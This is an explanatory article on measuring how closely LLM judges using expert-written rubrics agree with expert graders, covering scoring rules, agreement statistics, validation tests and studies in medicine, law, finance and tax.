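# How closely AI judges working from expert-written rubrics agree with the experts themselves

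## What is replaced when a judge applies an expert's criteria

Rubric-based grading scores open-ended answers, such as medical advice, a legal memo or a credit analysis, against a written list of criteria. Developers of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it for work that a program cannot check by matching text because there is no single correct wording. Language models now commonly do the grading, according to *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark that compares systems on a fixed set of long professional assignments.

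A judge who applies an expert's criteria replaces the expert label, a judgment that a qualified practitioner makes directly on one item after reading it. Expert labels are slow and expensive, so developers have practitioners write a rubric once, a list of criteria for what a good answer must contain and what it must avoid. The judge then applies the rubric to every answer. Usually the judge is a language model, an "LLM judge"; sometimes it is a non-expert rater, a person without the field's qualification who works from the same list. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) describes the approach as appealing in medicine because physicians write weighted criteria once and a model applies them consistently at scale. It also warns that a physician's authorship may guarantee that the criteria are clinically right but not that they measure well.

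When an AI judge applies an expert's rubric, the judge reads each answer in the expert's place. Her knowledge still affects the grading, but only to the extent that she wrote it into the rubric and the judge can understand what she meant.

### One answer and a four-line rubric

In an invented case, a parent writes that her seven-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.4 °C and asks what to do. Fever at that age can be the only sign of a serious infection, so the paediatrician who writes the rubric gives most of the points for advising the parent to see a doctor the same day. The paediatrician also deducts points for recommending ibuprofen, which is unsuitable for a baby that young. Two chatbots answer, and a judge marks each criterion as met or not met.

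| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to take the baby to a doctor today | +10 | met | met |
| Names warning signs that call for an ambulance | +5 | met | not met |
| Explains how to measure the temperature reliably | +3 | not met | met |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 | met | not met |
| Total | 18 possible | 7 | 13 |

The total follows the rule of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with physician-written rubrics. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, a Japanese adaptation of part of it, give the rule as the points of all met criteria divided by the largest possible number of positive points:

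$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i m_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points on criterion $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Answer A scores 7/18, or 0.39, and answer B scores 13/18, or 0.72. B ranks first. A developer who repeats this over many questions and averages the scores for each chatbot gets a league table.

That ranking depends on a single mark. Suppose answer A recommends Nurofen, a brand of ibuprofen, without using the word "ibuprofen", and the judge misses the connection. The judge then doesn't apply the penalty, A's score rises to 15/18, or 0.83, and the two answers switch places.

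Most real rubrics are longer. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task. The meaning of "rubric" also varies. *LifeSearch* (2026) uses the word for a single scoring requirement, so its 4,014 rubrics are 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task. Some benchmarks don't rank systems by adding up points. *GDP.pdf* (2026), a benchmark of questions about professional documents, reports the unweighted share of criteria that an answer meets but ranks systems by how often they meet every criterion of an item. *DAYJOB* also requires an answer to satisfy its rubric in full. Under that rule, answers A and B would both fail, so their results would no longer differ.

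### What an expert's reading costs

The clearest cost figures come from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations. Practitioners compared deliverables such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks without knowing who or what had made them. An expert new to a task needed 109 minutes on average to review a deliverable, at a cost of about $86. Doing the task from scratch took 404 minutes, so reviewing took more than a quarter as long. The dollar figure is probably too low, because it is based on median wages and the recruits were unusually experienced.

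For its main results, the team sampled each model three times on each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade each sample, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. If each comparison took as long as a first review, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost $170,000. Later reviews of a familiar task are presumably faster, so these figures are upper limits. The team also trained an automated grader that agreed with experts nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, but the team still recommended human grading. GDPval has since added an official rubric score, which *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) reports rather than the rate at which a model's work ties with or beats a professional's.

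An LLM judge makes it practical to grade more answers than experts have time to mark. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results, used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 answers on 41,180 physician-written criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. A physician who spent one minute on each mark would have needed nearly 690 hours.

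Training needs even more judgments than testing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people state which of two answers they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) works the same way, except that a language model states the preferences. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the term to Anthropic's work on "Constitutional AI", in which a model chose between answers using written principles. More recently, developers have begun to use rubric scores as the reward. Often a language model writes those rubrics too, and then the scores are not based on any practitioner's criteria. Whoever writes the rubric, an error it misses goes unpenalised in training as well as in testing, as Farrow,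 Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Rubrics Fail*.

Researchers still cite *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) in favour of LLM judges. In that study, GPT-4 and 58 people picked the better of two chatbot answers to 80 general questions. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. This is limited evidence about specialist work, because the 58 people were mostly graduate students, nobody supplied an expert's criteria, and agreement ranged from 70% for closely matched chatbots to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. GPT-4 also did badly where an answer could be plainly wrong, accepting an incorrect solution in 14 of 20 trials on maths questions.

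### Where expert judgment gets lost

Expert judgment can be lost in four ways. The rubric may omit something the expert would consider, the AI judge may misapply a criterion, or the weights may combine correct marks into a wrong total. The experts may also disagree among themselves, which leaves no single judgment to reproduce.

Omission is the hardest to notice from the scores. Suppose answer B also tells the parent to give paracetamol at ten times the proper dose. The paediatrician would reject the answer, but no line of her rubric mentions paracetamol, so B still scores 0.72. Farrow and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hundredfold dose error barely changes an answer's score. They also took model-written answers to questions from three medical benchmarks, inserted one clinically relevant error into each, and graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. On all three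 benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, examined 117 of the altered pairs, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

Because the errors were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often rubrics miss errors in real answers. It does help explain why they would, since someone writing a rubric can foresee that a bad answer might play down an emergency but can hardly list every wrong dose or threshold. Wrong doses and thresholds were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. Dixit and Hosseini looked for gaps directly by asking five language models to inspect the rubrics of HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark drawn from clinicians' own chats. By majority vote, the models judged that 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the question implied.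 This figure may be unreliable, because the models often disagreed about which rubrics were faulty and no clinician checked their judgments.

In the Nurofen case, the judge misapplied the rubric. The expert had foreseen the fault and written it down, but the judge missed it. Vague wording makes this more likely. If a parent is writing late in the evening, for example, it is unclear whether "go to the surgery when it opens" counts as telling her to see a doctor today. The paediatrician knows what she meant, but an LLM judge has to settle on one reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) argues that the resulting mark then looks as if it followed straight from the rubric, although the model has made a judgment of its own. The risk is greater with broad criteria such as "the advice is medically accurate", because the judge must decide what is medically accurate as well as how to read the criterion.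 In a separate test with paired correct and false answers, Farrow and colleagues found that three LLM judges of different ability performed very differently with a generic rubric, and that the gap narrowed as the criteria became more specific.

Even if the judge marks every criterion correctly, the total can produce a verdict that the expert would not give. An answer C that named the warning signs and explained the thermometer but advised waiting until tomorrow would earn 8 points, or 0.44, and beat answer A at 0.39. A paediatrician who read the two side by side would very likely put A first, because A at least gets the baby to a doctor. She chose the weights herself, but before she had seen these two answers.

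Dixit and Hosseini measured how much the arithmetic matters in practice. Many medical criteria bundle several requirements under "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". The researchers split these bundles into separate criteria, divided the points equally among them and regraded the same answers. Splitting "at least one" bundles lowered scores by as much as 15.9 percentage points on the conversations that contained them, while splitting "all of" bundles raised scores. The experiment cannot show which version is right. The physician may have meant exactly "at least one of", and only clinicians' own verdicts on the answers could settle the question.

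Improving the judge cannot resolve disagreement among the experts themselves. Two paediatricians may well differ over whether "watch out for anything unusual" counts as naming warning signs. When Hisada and colleagues had two physicians independently mark the same answers against 911 criteria, the physicians gave the same mark in 75.6% of cases. A judge that matched one of them perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the other on about a quarter of the marks. To score a judge, researchers must first choose a reference standard, the set of labels they treat as correct. They may use one expert's labels, a majority vote or an average, or have the disputed cases adjudicated, as Hisada and colleagues did with a group centred on physicians. Each method can produce a somewhat different set of labels for the judge to match.

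### Three questions that sound like one

A claim that a judge "agrees with experts" can mean that the judge marks individual criteria as an expert would, reaches the same overall verdict on an answer, or ranks competing systems in the same order. People often treat evidence for one of these as proof of the others.

A judge can reach a doubtful verdict from correct marks, as Answers A and C show, or a verdict close to the experts' from less accurate marks. The second happened in the validation of *iRULER* (2026), a writing-feedback tool, where two university writing tutors graded work alongside an LLM judge with a rubric. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's total scores matched the tutors' at 0.88, but its scores on single criteria matched at only 0.53 to 0.73, presumably because errors in opposite directions cancelled in the sum. With only two tutors the exact numbers mean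 little, but the pattern is expected whenever a total combines many noisy scores.

Rankings are even less sensitive to changes in the criteria. Hisada and colleagues graded 18 models twice, once with machine-translated HealthBench rubrics and once with versions that physicians had adapted to Japanese healthcare. The two rankings were similar, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.817, where 1 would mean an identical order. But when the same judge graded the same answers, 17.7% of its marks on reworded criteria flipped between the two versions, compared with 7.3% on unchanged criteria. In a case about acute chest pain, the translated rubric came from a Brazilian conversation and required Brazilian emergency numbers, so none of the 54 answers earned the points for calling an ambulance. When the rubric used the Japanese number, 48 of them earned those points.

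An error of that kind lowers every system's score by about the same amount, so it hardly changes their ranking. A difference in strictness can have the same effect. In the tests behind *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met for all 11 models than a judge aligned with physicians did, and the researchers had to check separately whether the ranking stayed the same. A developer can still use a uniformly harsh judge to choose between two chatbots, but a hospital cannot rely on one to decide whether a particular answer is safe to send to a patient, and a good rank correlation would not reveal the problem.

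## How agreement is measured and what the experts' own disagreement allows

Like rank correlation, other agreement statistics can be misleading. The same set of marks can make a judge look excellent on one statistic and worthless on another.

### Marks on single criteria

Raw agreement is the share of criteria on which the judge and the expert give the same mark:

$$p_o = \frac{\text{criteria with the same mark}}{\text{all criteria}}$$

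Raw agreement is how often the judge's mark matches the expert's, and it is easy to inflate. If experts mark 90 of 100 criteria as met, a judge that marks all 100 as met without reading anything will have 90% raw agreement.

Cohen's kappa shows whether the judge does better than chance. It compares the raw agreement with the agreement $p_e$ that the two would reach if each kept the same share of "met" marks but scattered them at random:

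$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = q_E\,q_J + (1-q_E)(1-q_J)$$

where $q_E$ and $q_J$ are the shares that the expert and the judge mark as met. Here $p_e = 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$, so kappa is 0.

Macro-F1 shows whether the judge handles the rare label as well as the common one. For each label, precision $P$ is the share of the judge's uses of that label that match the expert's, and recall $R$ is the share of the expert's uses that the judge finds. F1 combines the two, and macro-F1 averages the results:

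$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1(\text{met}) + F_1(\text{not met})}{2}$$

The judge that marks everything as met has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 for "met", which gives an F1 of 0.95. For "not met" the F1 is 0, because the judge never gives that label. The average of the two F1 scores is about 0.47.

Suppose a second judge also matches the experts on 90 of the 100 criteria. It recognises eight of the ten failures but wrongly fails eight of the 90 criteria that were met. The table compares the two judges and adds Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic. AC1 has the same form as kappa but sets $p_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average of the judge's and the experts' shares of "met" marks, so the correction is small when one label is much more common.

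| | Marks everything as met | Recognises 8 of the 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Only kappa and macro-F1 separate the useful judge from the useless one, and AC1 scores the useless one slightly higher. The choice of statistic therefore limits what readers can learn from *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a medical benchmark in which two physicians checked the judge on 292 criteria from 50 cases. *LiveMedBench* reports the physicians' agreement with each other as AC1 and the judge's agreement with the physicians as macro-F1, so readers cannot compare the two figures to tell whether the judge is as reliable as a physician.

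Kappa has a drawback too, because it depends on how common each label is. A judge who gets 90% of the met criteria and 90% of the unmet ones right has a kappa of 0.80 if the experts mark half the criteria as met, but only 0.59 if they mark 90% as met. The balance varies between benchmarks. In the data that *ClinConsensus* used to train a judge on physicians' marks, 47.1% of the marks were "met", so a judge would have gained very little by marking everything as met. Macro-F1 also depends on the balance, since guessing by coin toss scores 0.50 when the labels are balanced and about 0.40 when 90% are "met".

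### Points and rankings

Many rubrics allow partial credit, and then "the same mark" is too strict a test. The intraclass correlation (ICC) gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. In the version that researchers write as ICC(2,1), which describes a single rater's scores, it is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

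where $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ is the variance that arises because some raters are stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}$ covers everything else. A value near 1 means that it hardly matters who did the grading. The ICC also falls when the answers are all of similar quality, even if the raters are as careful as before, because there is less real variation for them to detect.

Rank correlations are for deciding which of several answers or systems is better. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each item, and Kendall's counts pairs of items:

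$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs both raters put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Both formulas assume no ties. A variant of Kendall's coefficient, tau-b, adjusts the denominator for ties, which are common when an item is worth only a few points. Spearman's coefficient penalises one large displacement more heavily, but Kendall's is easier to interpret. Without ties, a Kendall value of 0.8 means the two raters order 90% of the pairs the same way.

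If an expert gives five answers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points and a judge gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both rank correlations are a perfect 1. The ICC is only 0.48 because it counts the judge's lower scores as disagreement.

### The experts' agreement as a yardstick

None of these numbers has a natural passing mark, because experts sometimes disagree with one another too. Researchers usually compare the judge with a majority label. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also sometimes miss the majority label, so the highest score one can reasonably expect depends on the task and is usually unknown. The obvious remedy is to report how often two experts agree and check whether the judge does at least as well, but this comparison favours the judge if done carelessly.

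Suppose three experts mark criteria as met or not met, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

The majority of the three is right more often than any one of them, because a single mistake gets outvoted:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

A judge who is also right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, agrees with this majority in

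$$0.8 \times 0.896 + 0.2 \times 0.104 \approx 0.74$$

of cases. A paper that reported "74% judge–expert agreement, against 68% between experts" would make an exact equal look superior. The extra six points come from the reference standard, since the judge faced a cleaned-up majority label while each expert faced one colleague's raw label.

The opposite mistake can make the judge look worse than it is. If each expert is compared with a majority that includes her own vote, she matches it 84% of the time, because she differs from it only when both colleagues agree on a different answer. The judge has no vote in that majority and still matches it 74% of the time, so it appears ten points worse than an expert even though it is equally good.

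Leaving one expert out fixes both comparisons. The researcher sets one expert aside, then measures how often the judge matches the remaining two and how often the excluded expert matches them on the same items. The researcher repeats this for each expert and averages the results. In the example, the judge and the experts both average 68%. With more than three experts, the researcher can instead compare the judge and the excluded expert with the majority of the rest, as long as both are compared with exactly the same labels.

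### Three graders of tax-law answers

Experts disagreed badly in a real case from tax law. In *SteuerLLM*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 115 questions from German university exams. They split the reference solutions into 752 statements, each worth a set number of points, and GPT-4o decided how much credit an answer earned for each statement. Three people then graded a sample by hand. Two had worked on AI for a firm that serves tax advisers, and the third was a trained economist who researched AI in taxation.

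The three graders had an ICC of 0.367 on the 20 statements they all graded, and they gave identical scores on only three. Yet GPT-4o's scores tracked the graders' average well across 59 statements, with a Kendall's tau-b of 0.718 (95% confidence interval 0.599 to 0.820).

The judge's 0.718 agreement with the experts can't be compared directly with the experts' 0.367 agreement with one another. The two figures are different statistics on different sets of statements, and a strict grader lowers the ICC without lowering Kendall's coefficient. The proper comparison is with Kendall's coefficient between pairs of graders, which Wind and colleagues describe as moderate for one pair and weak for the two pairs that involved the third grader. This comparison favours GPT-4o, but it covers only 20 statements, and much of the disagreement comes from one unusual grader.

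The word "average" also promises more than the design delivered. Apart from the 20 shared statements, each statement went to one grader, so at least 39 of the 59 "averages" are one person's score. Real averaging would have helped. If a single grader's scores have an ICC of $R$, the mean of $k$ graders has a reliability of

$$R_k = \frac{kR}{1+(k-1)R}$$

With $R = 0.367$, three graders reach 0.63, and reaching 0.9 would take about 16. Some of the 101 statements the team selected for human grading are also missing from the comparison, and the methods section accounts for only four of them.

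Wind and colleagues also favoured statements for which GPT-4o had awarded partial credit, since these are the hardest to grade. Many parts of an ordinary exam answer clearly earn full credit or none, and the three would presumably have agreed more often on those, so 0.367 is a poor estimate of agreement over a whole exam. The result supports using GPT-4o to rank models by the quality of their tax answers. It doesn't show that GPT-4o awards the right number of points, because a judge who always gave half the proper credit would have had the same rank correlation.

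### Judges who make the same mistakes

The yardstick arithmetic assumed independent errors, which is optimistic for language models that have learned from much the same text. Shared errors can raise agreement while making a panel of judges less useful. If three LLM judges are each right on 80% of criteria and their errors are independent, any two agree 68% of the time and a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three are wrong on the same 20% of criteria, they always agree, but the majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

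Agreement among judges is therefore a weak substitute for agreement with experts. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used it only as a filter. They had three locally run models and two commercial ones score the feedback of an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, two of the local models agreed with the commercial models about as well as the commercial models agreed with each other. No dental hygienist had graded any of the feedback, and the team warns that judges with a shared bias can agree and still be wrong. One commercial judge flagged hallucinations that no other judge reported, and without expert labels it's impossible to tell whether they were real. As a last step, the team proposes having experts grade independently and comparing judge–expert agreement with expert–expert agreement.

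Experts and judges can also share an error. If a physician and a language model have both learned an outdated dosing rule, the judge will match the expert's label and both will be wrong. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that this limits every test that relies on human labels.

### How much a small sample can show

Expert labels are expensive, so validation samples tend to be small. For a raw agreement $p$ on $n$ independent items, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

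$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An observed agreement of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points with 50 items and 8 points with 100. The illusory six-point difference in the yardstick example would be hard to distinguish from noise in most validation studies.

Criteria from the same case are not independent, since a judge who misunderstands an answer may get several of its criteria wrong. Yan and colleagues used 292 criteria from only 50 cases, about six per case. If the criteria were independent, the margin of error around 80% agreement would be 4.6 points. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between marks within a case, 292 criteria provide about as much information as 148 independent ones, and the margin grows to 6.4 points. Resampling whole cases instead of single criteria accounts for this correlation, but not for the uncertainty that comes from having only two physicians.

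A small study also makes it easy to find "no significant difference" between a judge and an expert. That result can mean that the two are equally good or that the study was too small to tell them apart. To support replacing the expert, researchers have to start by assuming that the judge is worse by more than some tolerable amount, then look for evidence against that assumption.

### The alternative annotator test

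Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) combined this reversed burden of proof with the leave-one-out comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test needs at least three people to label the same items, and they recommend using 50 to 100 items. With experts as the raters, the test works as follows.

1. Set aside one expert, $j$.
2. On each item, measure how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining experts, and how well expert $j$'s label matches them. For categories such as met and not met, the measure is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label. For numerical scores, it is the typical distance from their scores.
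3. Calculate $\rho^f_j$, the share of items on which the judge matches the others at least as well as expert $j$ does, and $\rho^h_j$, the share on which expert $j$ matches them at least as well as the judge does. A tie counts towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to see whether the data rule out $\rho^f_j \le \rho^h_j - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge's lower cost.
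5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several related tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the experts.

Averaging $\rho^f_j$ over the experts gives the "average advantage probability", which Calderon and colleagues suggest for comparing judges with one another.

Whether a judge passes depends heavily on $\varepsilon$, the allowance for how much worse than the human annotators it can be. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers, reasoning that replacing an expert saves more money and effort. A judge therefore gets the most leeway where labels are hardest to produce. In their data, nearly every model they examined passed when $\varepsilon$ was above 0.3, and nearly every one failed when it was below 0.05. Because of the allowance, passing doesn't show that a judge is as good as the annotators.

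An allowance of 0.2 can be large enough to pass a judge who tosses a coin. With the three experts who are each right 80% of the time, an equally good judge has an advantage probability of 0.89, because most comparisons end in a tie. The coin-tossing judge has one of 0.74, while the expert does at least as well as the coin on 92% of items. The difference of 0.18 is smaller than the allowance, so the coin would pass with several thousand items, though it would usually fail with 100 because the difference is too uncertain at that size. Calderon and colleagues warn that low agreement among the human raters makes the result less reliable, and they advise an $\varepsilon$ below 0.1 in that case, which would exclude the coin.

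Skewed labels cause problems here too. In one set of machine-written summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral, a small model, also tended to give the top score. It had an advantage probability of 0.87 on that aspect, compared with around 0.45 for the other models, but its correlation with the human scores over the whole dataset was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels.

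Their results include a real example of the yardstick problem. Three experts had compared pairs of conversations from MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced, and any two of them agreed 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, so it looked slightly better than an expert. But in the alternative annotator test, it didn't win against any of the three, even with the full allowance of 0.2. The 68% agreement wasn't a good reason to replace the experts, though the test result doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse, since only about two experts had labelled each comparison and the test had little power.

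Success also varied within a single task. Models assessing photographs of skin lesions passed when judging colour features but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who tested only the overall score would miss this.

Many rubric projects have only one expert. For these, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that compares how well the judge and non-expert raters match the expert's labels. It shows whether the judge is a better substitute for the expert than the available raters, but not whether the judge is good enough. A team can make almost any model win by recruiting careless raters.

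The original test also requires the same people to label many items in common, which busy specialists often can't do. Omar and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers who devised that test, removed this requirement. They draw three human labels for each item, replace one at random with the judge's label, and compare agreement in the all-human and mixed panels over many resamples of the data. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of raters. The judge may increase the human disagreement by at most 10%, so if the human panels have an alpha of 0.50, the mixed panels must be reliably above 0.45.

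Omar and colleagues tried this test with 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 pairings, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. On one set of photographs with known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. About 100 items were often enough. The test becomes meaningless when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2.

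### Criteria with more than one defensible mark

So far, disagreement has counted as error, but sometimes two experts disagree because the criterion allows both marks, as with "go to the surgery when it opens" in the fever example. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such a rating task indeterminate and show that the usual validation can select the wrong judge for such tasks.

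Measured agreement depends partly on the form that raters fill in. Under forced choice, a rater who finds both marks reasonable still has to pick one. In response set elicitation, as Guerdan and colleagues call it, the rater ticks every reasonable mark. Suppose 30 of 100 criteria are ambiguous, and the experts, when forced to choose, mark all 30 as not met. Judge A also rates these 30 as ambiguous but, when forced to choose, marks them as met, and it is right on the 70 clear criteria. Judge B marks the 30 as not met but gets ten of the clear criteria wrong. Forced-choice agreement is 70% for A and 90% for B, so a developer would choose B, even though B gave ten indefensible marks and A gave none.

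Guerdan and colleagues separate three reasons why human labels vary: raters understand the item differently, they make slips, and they have different ways of choosing when more than one option seems right. For each item they write the distribution of forced choices as

$$O = F\,E\,\theta^*$$

where $\theta^*$ is the distribution of the response sets that raters would give if they were careful, $E$ contains the probabilities of slips, and $F$ contains the probabilities of picking each option from a given set. Ordinary validation data record only $O$. Two groups of experts with quite different views of an answer can produce the same $O$, and a majority vote then discards even the information about how divided they were.

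To see how much this matters, they had five commercial language models rate the toxicity of online comments and assessed each model on the decisions its ratings would lead to, such as which comments to suppress. The model chosen by the usual validation method performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by their alternative. Toxicity is more contested than most medical or legal criteria, so the loss in expert fields may well be smaller. The rubric's author can also settle some ambiguities by saying what she meant, which nobody can do for the word "toxic".

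The simplest precaution is to add a third option, such as "maybe", and tell raters to use it whenever both marks are reasonable. Recovering response sets from old forced-choice labels is harder, because it requires estimating $E$ and $F$. The model also assumes that all raters make errors equally often and resolve ambiguity in the same way. A strict paediatrician and a lenient one would violate the second assumption even if they agreed about which criteria were ambiguous.

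## Studies that compare judges and experts criterion by criterion

Researchers usually check an AI judge by having it and human experts mark the same answers against the same rubric criteria. They then compare how closely the judge agrees with the experts and how closely the experts agree with each other. Because everyone uses the same criteria, these studies test the marking but don't show whether the rubric itself is sound.

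Most of these studies find that the judge agrees with an expert about as often as a second expert does. Much of the evidence is medical, but two studies are from other fields. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on legal and financial advice, and *FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested them on long financial reports.

Some of the studies report Cohen's kappa and others macro-F1, but the two statistics are closely related. When two raters mark the same criteria as met or not met,

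$$\kappa \ge 2F - 1$$

where $F$ is their macro-F1. The two sides are equal if both raters mark the same share of criteria as met. The table gives macro-F1 throughout, and the figures for Luan and colleagues are approximate conversions from kappa.

| Study | Experts | Marks compared | Reference standard | Judge–expert | Expert–expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues, law and finance | Two per task | Two answers to each of 101 tasks | Each expert | 0.80 (GPT-4.1) | 0.81 |
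| Luan and colleagues, finance | Three analysts | 4,052 | Each analyst | about 0.85 | about 0.81 |
| *Does the Citation Matter?*, HealthBench | HealthBench's physicians | 3,000 | Individual physicians | 0.71 (GPT-4.1) | 0.68 |
| Hisada and colleagues, part of HealthBench | HealthBench's physicians | 412 | Individual physicians | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Hisada and colleagues, Japanese version | Two per case, from a group of eight | 997 | Adjudicated marks | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.76 |
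| *ClinConsensus*, Chinese medicine | Groups of 90 and 45 physicians | 82,500 | Each group | 0.76 (GPT-5.1), 0.83 (trained judge) | 0.77 |
| Yan and colleagues, medicine | Two physicians | 292 | The two physicians | 0.76 (GPT-4.1) | 0.89 |

### Law and finance

Akyürek and colleagues at the data company Scale AI collected 1,100 tasks from 182 professionals. The lawyers had a law degree, and the finance specialists had a master's degree, a professional charter or at least six years of experience. To choose a judge, the team had two experts and three language models mark the answers that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave to 101 of the tasks. Tasks in the benchmark have about 18 criteria on average, so each rater probably gave around 3,500 marks.

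GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at a kappa of 0.605 and o4-mini at 0.603, both slightly above the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.589. On macro-F1, the experts scored slightly higher than GPT-4.1, at 0.813 against 0.802. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lower on both measures, at 0.535 and 0.765, so a developer can't assume that every recent model will match experts this closely. The team chose o4-mini because it cost less than GPT-4.1.

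The experts' macro-F1 and kappa are hard to reconcile. If both describe the same pooled marks, a macro-F1 of 0.813 implies a kappa of at least 0.626, but the reported kappa is 0.589. The figures for all three models are consistent with this bound. If the experts' macro-F1 is right, they agreed with each other slightly more than any model agreed with them. If the error is in the macro-F1 and their kappa is right, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were slightly ahead on both measures. The gap is about two points or less either way, so the study supports rough parity but doesn't show who was better.

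Luan and colleagues studied reports that ten commercial products wrote in response to 104 questions from users of a financial research service. Three financial analysts, each with about ten years of experience, marked 4,052 pairings of a criterion with a report, as did GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. On average, a model and an analyst gave the same mark 84.8% of the time (kappa 0.694), compared with 81.1% for two analysts (kappa 0.622). The two analysts who agreed most had a kappa of 0.678, which was still below the average for a model and an analyst.

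The paper's own counts suggest that the models lead by one to three points instead of nearly four. All three analysts gave the same mark on 3,112 of the 4,052 items. If every mark was a yes or a no, exactly one of the three pairs of analysts must have agreed on each remaining item, so average agreement between two analysts would be 84.5%. By the same reasoning, agreement between a model and an analyst would be between 85.4% and 87.3%.

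The paper also gives a much higher figure, 98.7%, for the 2,867 easy items, on which the three models agreed among themselves and so did the three analysts. On the other 1,185 items, the models' majority mark matched the analysts' majority mark only about 70% of the time.

Another reason for caution about this study as evidence on expert rubrics is that language models, rather than analysts, derived the criteria from the reports. These criteria may therefore suit a language model judge better than an analyst's criteria would.

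### HealthBench in English and Japanese

HealthBench includes a large set of marks by physicians, which other researchers can use to test a judge. *Does the Citation Matter?* used a random sample of 3,000 of these marked examples and found a macro-F1 of 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.681 between physicians. The judge therefore agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other, as in OpenAI's original check. Both levels of agreement are low, corresponding to kappas of only about 0.41 and 0.36 if physicians and judge marked similar shares of the criteria as met.

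Hisada and colleagues found the opposite in a smaller part of the same data, where physicians agreed with each other more than the judges agreed with them. Their Japanese benchmark shares 52 conversations with the physician-marked set, which supplied 412 items and 852 marks from physicians. Judges working in English scored 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who scored 0.728 against each other. With only 52 conversations, the margin of error is several points, and the team had kept only conversations with patients and other lay users. The result doesn't overturn the larger check, but it makes it risky to claim that a judge beats physicians on HealthBench without specifying which part of the data.

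In the Japanese data, the physicians agreed with the adjudicated marks more closely than any AI judge did. Across 77 cases, the two physicians on each case scored 0.858 and 0.898 against those marks, while the nine judges (different models, or the same model with different settings) scored between 0.795 and 0.851. The physicians scored only 0.756 against each other, but that figure compares their raw marks, so it isn't directly comparable with the judges' scores.

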